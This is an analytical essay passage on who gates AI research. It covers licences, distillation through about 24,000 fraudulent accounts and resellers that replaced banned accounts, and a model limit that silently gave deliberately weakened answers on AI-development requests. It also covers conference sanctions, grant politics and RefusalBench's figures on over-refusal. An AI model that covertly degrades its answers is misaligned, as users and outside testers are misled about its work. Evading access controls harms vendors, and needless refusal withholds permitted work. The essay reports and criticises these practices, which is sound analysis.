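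Licence restrictions often disappear as others build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into software applications and found that in 35.5 per cent of cases the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same tendency when people adapted one model to make another, even where the original licence required them to pass its terms on. Both studies measured changes in licence terms, not whether anyone went on to do the restricted work. A developer who drops a ban on weapons work may have no interest in weapons, but the next user will not see the ban.

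Nobody has a good way to find out whether users obey license terms. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can detect a licensed model inside a program but may not reveal what people do with it. They call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking".

A developer who did find a breach might not be able to sue. These licences rely on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers a model. It also cites an argument that developers can't sue people who received the model from someone else. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) predicted that an independent developer would struggle to enforce terms against a large corporation. It suggested that providing access through an API might make enforcement easier, but the developer would then have to give up open release, which is what made the licence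 necessary.

Platforms can enforce a licence without going to court. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the licence of an underlying component banned political activities. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would regard the songs as legitimate satire. The case does not show that platforms enforce licences against dangerous work.

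Licences may still influence people who want to behave well. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes them as better at setting norms than at binding anyone. But a researcher who dislikes the terms can often choose another model. Z.ai released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how a model is used, so the group with the network agent could build on it without breaking any licence.

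### Copying models through the API

Even when a vendor keeps its weights secret, a rival can use the vendor's model to help build a substitute through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit rivals from distilling theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways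 around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Banning accounts did not end the copying, because the companies bought access through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copiers gained. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analysis of a model that Moonshot released in July, instead credits the company with applying known methods well, including in its work on data, algorithms and training environments. Moonshot made the best open-weight model in December. If copying explains much of that success, better detection could lengthen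 the gap. Otherwise, it will depend mostly on Moonshot's own research and computing power.

Honest researchers bear some of the burden of detection. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because copiers often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. The university group could face more questions because of what rival companies did.

### Is a rule worth having if people can avoid it?

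Supporters of gatekeeping can accept that most blocked work could move elsewhere and still defend the rules. They would argue that vendors' rules can delay dangerous work, make it more expensive and leave a record of who attempted it, even when they don't stop it.

The defenders who used Mythos Preview found that the delay is real. The extra expense is less certain. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. The greater burden is probably the skill and time needed to install the model, run it and cope with its weaknesses. This could deter a novice but would be little obstacle to a government laboratory.

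The most underrated benefit of vendor restrictions may be the records vendors keep of how people use their services. Anthropic traced some of the copying to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and a blocked request about the chikungunya virus led it to a platform serving dozens of scientists. In both cases the restrictions failed to keep people out, but Anthropic learned what they were doing. A vendor can monitor people only while they use its service, and refusing too readily may drive them to machines where nobody can monitor them. For work of moderate risk, it may therefore be safer to let a vetted researcher continue under monitoring than to refuse.

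Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the opposite view, that there is little point in arguing about access to closed models when open-weight ones are so close behind. This goes too far while the gap in cybersecurity is still around half a year, but it is a good objection to restrictions that outlast the gap. If an open-weight model can already do what the group with the network agent is asking for, a vendor's refusal inconveniences the group and protects almost no one. Vendors could review each restriction whenever a better open-weight model appears.

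Governments could instead try to restrict open-weight models. The United States debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban might have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but it could not have bound Moonshot or Z.ai in China or recalled the copies of their models that people had already downloaded.

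## Whose interests do the gatekeepers serve?

A researcher who can't find a good enough open-weight model has to accept a vendor's rules, and may reasonably wonder whether the vendor wrote them to prevent harm or to hold back competitors. Capture can come from the gatekeeper's own business interests or from a government, a sponsor or a large group of its members. Outsiders can rarely prove capture, because the same rule may both reduce a real danger and hurt a rival.

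### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. In it, the company disclosed a limit on help with developing frontier language models, including designing AI chips and building systems that spread training across many machines. Fable's filters for biology and hacking openly passed requests to a weaker model, but for AI development Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer with no visible sign to the user.

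Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the original passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly retraining the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 per cent of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3). They probably sent much more than average, so the real share was probably lower, but the weakened answers could still have mattered a great deal to a few customers.

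If the university group had decided to train its own model for the network agent and asked Fable how to divide the work among several hundred chips, the group might have received a plausible plan that ran badly and blamed its own idea. Outside testers would have had a similar problem, because they could not have distinguished a weakness in the model from a restriction.

Researchers objected within hours. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

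In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release Fable quickly with few false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the company preferred an earlier launch to telling customers when it was giving them worse answers.

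### Was the limit about safety or competition?

In the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic worries about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It says it is uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argues that a filter also stops the developers most willing to break the terms. Those developers may well be the least careful about safety.

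Anthropic also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own AI chips. A company that sincerely feared a careless race to build more powerful AI might well impose such a limit.

But Anthropic also competes with the developers it was refusing to help, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public about a week earlier. It called the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in one of the card's headings. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the secrecy strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate danger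 to justify monopoly.

Reporting its own tests in the same card, Anthropic says that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and that the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The model may therefore not transform a rival's research either. Still, a smaller acceleration could matter, and a developer that is behind might gain more from the model than Anthropic does.

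Mowshowitz considers the restriction legitimate, whatever mix of safety and competitive motives lay behind it, and thinks the serious mistake was hiding it. This seems right, since a company has no general duty to help its rivals. But a company that gives safety as its reason should expect people to ask for evidence, including evidence about its own conduct.

### What remains of the limit, and the older bans on competing models

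The limit remained after the apology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page that covers Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, still lists "a narrow set" of AI development tasks that the filters block, including distributed training, chip design and writing low-level software for "certain non-standard chips". The last item fits the concern about foreign chips. It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the limit in Fable 5.2.

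Anthropic has trusted-access programmes for security and biology, but the help page describes none for AI developers. Competition could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's stated fear of speeding up the AI race, because a developer's work could still do that after Anthropic had vetted its identity. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests about AI development, even when the user gets no answer from Fable, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filter. It does not charge for security requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic reports that its filters for AI development are among its most accurate, but a researcher they wrongly block may still have to pay.

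Anthropic describes bans on building competing models as standard across the industry, and its main rivals have had them. In 2024 OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API forbade using the service to do so. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 was broader in one respect, because it barred people from using the model's output to improve any other large language model, competing or not. Meta dropped that ban a year later with Llama 3.1. In January 2025 DeepSeek expressly allowed people to train other models on the output of its R1 model.

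The clauses from OpenAI and Google apply only if the new model competes with the vendor's, however careful or reckless its developer is. A reckless developer with no competing product would not break them. Vendors are entitled to set ordinary commercial terms like these, but the terms are poor evidence of concern about safety. The clauses also leave academics unsure whether they are covered. A university laboratory that trains a language model and gives it away may not think of itself as a competitor, but a vendor that sells a similar model might see it as one.

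### NeurIPS between American sanctions and a Chinese boycott

A conference does not sell models, but it has to obey the law where it is based and depends on authors and reviewers from elsewhere. These needs conflicted in March 2026 at NeurIPS, whose foundation is in San Diego.

On 23 March NeurIPS published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covers many more restrictions than the conference is legally required to follow. The rule in effect excluded Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Read literally, it would have barred a Huawei engineer's paper on compressing photographs but allowed a paper on an autonomous hacking agent from a university under no sanctions.

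The China Computer Federation, a professional society, called for a boycott unless NeurIPS changed the rule, and senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential scientific body, stopped accepting applications for travel funding to the conference.

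NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The organisers replaced the link with one to a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as targeting drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

CAST also announced in its *Statement* (2026) that scientists applying for its projects could no longer present papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements. The Wire China reported on 19 April that CAST was holding to this position. The penalty applies only to CAST's own projects, and CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies evaluate them fairly. But a Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper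 would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

The boycott worked partly because NeurIPS needs Chinese researchers. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there. A large group of members pushed the conference to correct a rule that was broader than the law required, and that is hard to call capture. After the correction, however, CAST was using its control over money and career credit to punish Chinese scientists for choosing a particular conference. It had become a gatekeeper applying political pressure, and its rule had nothing to do with the danger of the research.

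The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many computing journals, had a similar dispute in 2019. After the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the IEEE told its editors not to use the company's employees as peer reviewers. Chinese scientists protested. The IEEE lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified that the restrictions did not prevent Huawei staff from reviewing.

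In both disputes, the organisers first adopted a rule stricter than the law required. A venue's lawyers have good reason to be cautious, since a breach of sanctions can be costly and excessive caution mostly harms the excluded authors. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," an American computer science professor told The Wire China about dealings with Chinese colleagues.

Venues can sometimes get the government to relax its position. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS could at least say whether it had asked that office for an exemption. An April version of the NeurIPS handbook does not give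 that information, and under "Institutional Eligibility" it only refers authors to State Department guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026).

### Political control of American grants

Funders are more exposed to government influence than conferences are, because many funders are government bodies. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) and 41 other departments and agencies proposed to rewrite the rules for federal grants in every field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

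Under the proposal, senior political appointees would review research projects before an agency funded them. They would have to ensure that discretionary grants "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer reviewers' recommendations would "remain advisory", and appointees could not routinely defer to them. Research!America (2026), an advocacy group for medical research, accepts that agency leaders have always had some discretion over grants, but objects that the rule would make political review a formal requirement and reduce expert advice to one factor among many.

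Under proposed federal rules, agencies could end a grant that no longer fitted their priorities or the national interest, according to AABB's *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant-making Rules* (2026). They could do so even if the researcher had done nothing wrong. NIH, by contrast, punished Martin Cline for a breach, and he could appeal. The proposal would also limit the use of grants to pay publication costs, which would give the government some influence over where scientists publish.

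The government's stated aims include transparency, accountability and less paperwork for grant holders, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A reasonable argument for giving elected officials a larger role is that the public pays for the research, while peer reviewers are unelected and may favour their own specialties. The power to end grants quickly could also help an agency stop an experiment that had become dangerous.

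Critics think the proposal goes much further than that. An editorial in *Science* warned of political review for every funding decision and the cancellation of multi-year grants without due process, as Turner reports in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. In July, Senate Democrats asked OMB to withdraw the rule. They argued that it exceeded OMB's legal authority and weakened Congress's control of spending, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.

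The critics' concern is easy to see in AI. The group with the network agent would probably do well if appointees judged grants by presidential priorities, since Trump had asked officials to look for grant money for finding software vulnerabilities. A group studying whether federal agencies use AI unfairly might do badly, even though its results couldn't be used to break into a hospital's computers. Appointees could make both decisions without considering which project was more dangerous.

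OMB took comments until 13 July and wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*. It is unclear whether OMB has adopted a final version.

### Company money and company people at conferences

Companies can influence a venue less openly, by sponsoring it, supplying its organisers and reviewers, or paying for the research it publishes. Several researchers have measured how common these ties are, but what the companies get in return is much harder to measure.

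*Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) covers the sponsors of 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. About 98 per cent of the conferences had a corporate sponsor at some point. The share with sponsors rose from under 50 to over 70 per cent between 2005 and 2009. Sponsorship in machine learning and computer vision grew greatly after 2015, and one computer vision conference had more than 100 sponsors in 2017. Fewer than 20 per cent of the companies accounted for 80 per cent of the sponsorships. Wang counted sponsorships rather than money, and did not examine whether sponsors affected which papers a conference accepted.

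Company researchers also help run the conferences. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a big technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured the heads of AI at big banks. NeurIPS's ethics review chairs for 2026 include people from Microsoft Research and Intel Labs. These ties do not show that the researchers favour their employers, and a conference that excluded company staff would lose many of the people who know the technology best.

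Under its conflict-of-interest rules, NeurIPS hides a submission from reviewers who have worked at the same institution as an author in the past three years. It also asks about family ties, former supervisors and recent co-authors. These checks should stop a Google employee from reviewing a Google paper. They are less suited to a university paper that criticises a Google product, because a reviewer from Google may have no connection with the paper's authors.

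Companies' part in writing papers is easier to count:

- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are a lower bound, because authors don't always acknowledge their funding, and the database did not cover NeurIPS.
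- Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28 per cent of almost 59,000 papers on language technology had an author who worked for a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

The best measurement of editors' and reviewers' ties to industry comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for recent funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment there, or collaboration with their staff. About half the articles had an author with such a tie, but only a fifth disclosed one. Of the papers with an academic editor, 35 per cent had an editor with a recent tie, and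 none disclosed it. About 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers whose names were public also had a recent tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles about users who share misinformation had more company ties than expected, while articles about how platforms work had fewer. This pattern would fit a company preference for research that blames users rather than products, but they could not show that company money had redirected anyone's attention. A scientist may choose a topic first and find a willing company later. A past collaboration with one Microsoft employee is also a weak reason to doubt an editor's judgement.

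Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI conferences. A direct test of capture would compare how reviewers with and without company ties score papers that criticise a company's product. NeurIPS already runs controlled experiments on its review process, so it could probably run this test.

### Telling capture from prudence

Four questions can help separate a prudent rule from a captured one, although a rule can fail one of them for innocent reasons.

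| Rule | Does it bind its maker? | Does it follow danger? | Can people appeal? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's original limit | No | Partly | No, since users would not notice it | In the system card, but with no notice to users |
| Fable 5's limit after the apology | No | Partly | They can send feedback to Anthropic | Yes |
| NeurIPS's first sanctions rule | Not relevant | No | Protest worked within four days | Yes |
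| Proposed US grant rules | Officials keep wide discretion | No | Critics fear cancellation without due process | Yes |

An organization is more likely to be sincere about a rule that works against its own interests. Howard proposed a version of the Fable limit that would bind Anthropic, under which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. That would slow frontier research without increasing the leader's advantage. But a company can have good reasons to trust its own staff with something it withholds from strangers, as a pharmacy does. Such a company could at least let outside auditors check how its staff use the model.

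A researcher can test whether a gatekeeper's rule depends on danger by changing one fact at a time. Turner describes RefusalBench, a test in which the company Applied Scientific Intelligence sent 19 models sets of biology requests that involved the same task but different levels of risk. On identical requests, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, and the models that refused most were often the worst at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The company sells AI tools for biology, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but the method is sound. Researchers could also use it to test whether rivalry affects a vendor's decisions, by comparing requests that carry similar risks but threaten the vendor's sales to different degrees. A similar comparison could show whether a vendor suspends outside testers mainly when they find embarrassing faults.

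An appeal is most useful when the person deciding it has no stake in the result. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks, which may well improve the filter, but its own staff judge the reports. The same objection applies to governments. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos in June, it gave Anthropic no detailed case to answer.

Publishing its restrictions is the easiest step for a gatekeeper to take, and it lets others answer the remaining questions. It need not help attackers much, since a vendor can announce which subjects it restricts and tell users when it has restricted an answer, while keeping secret how its filter works. Researchers learned of Fable's hidden limit only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. If another vendor weakened its model's answers without disclosing it, customers might conclude that the model was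 bad at the task.
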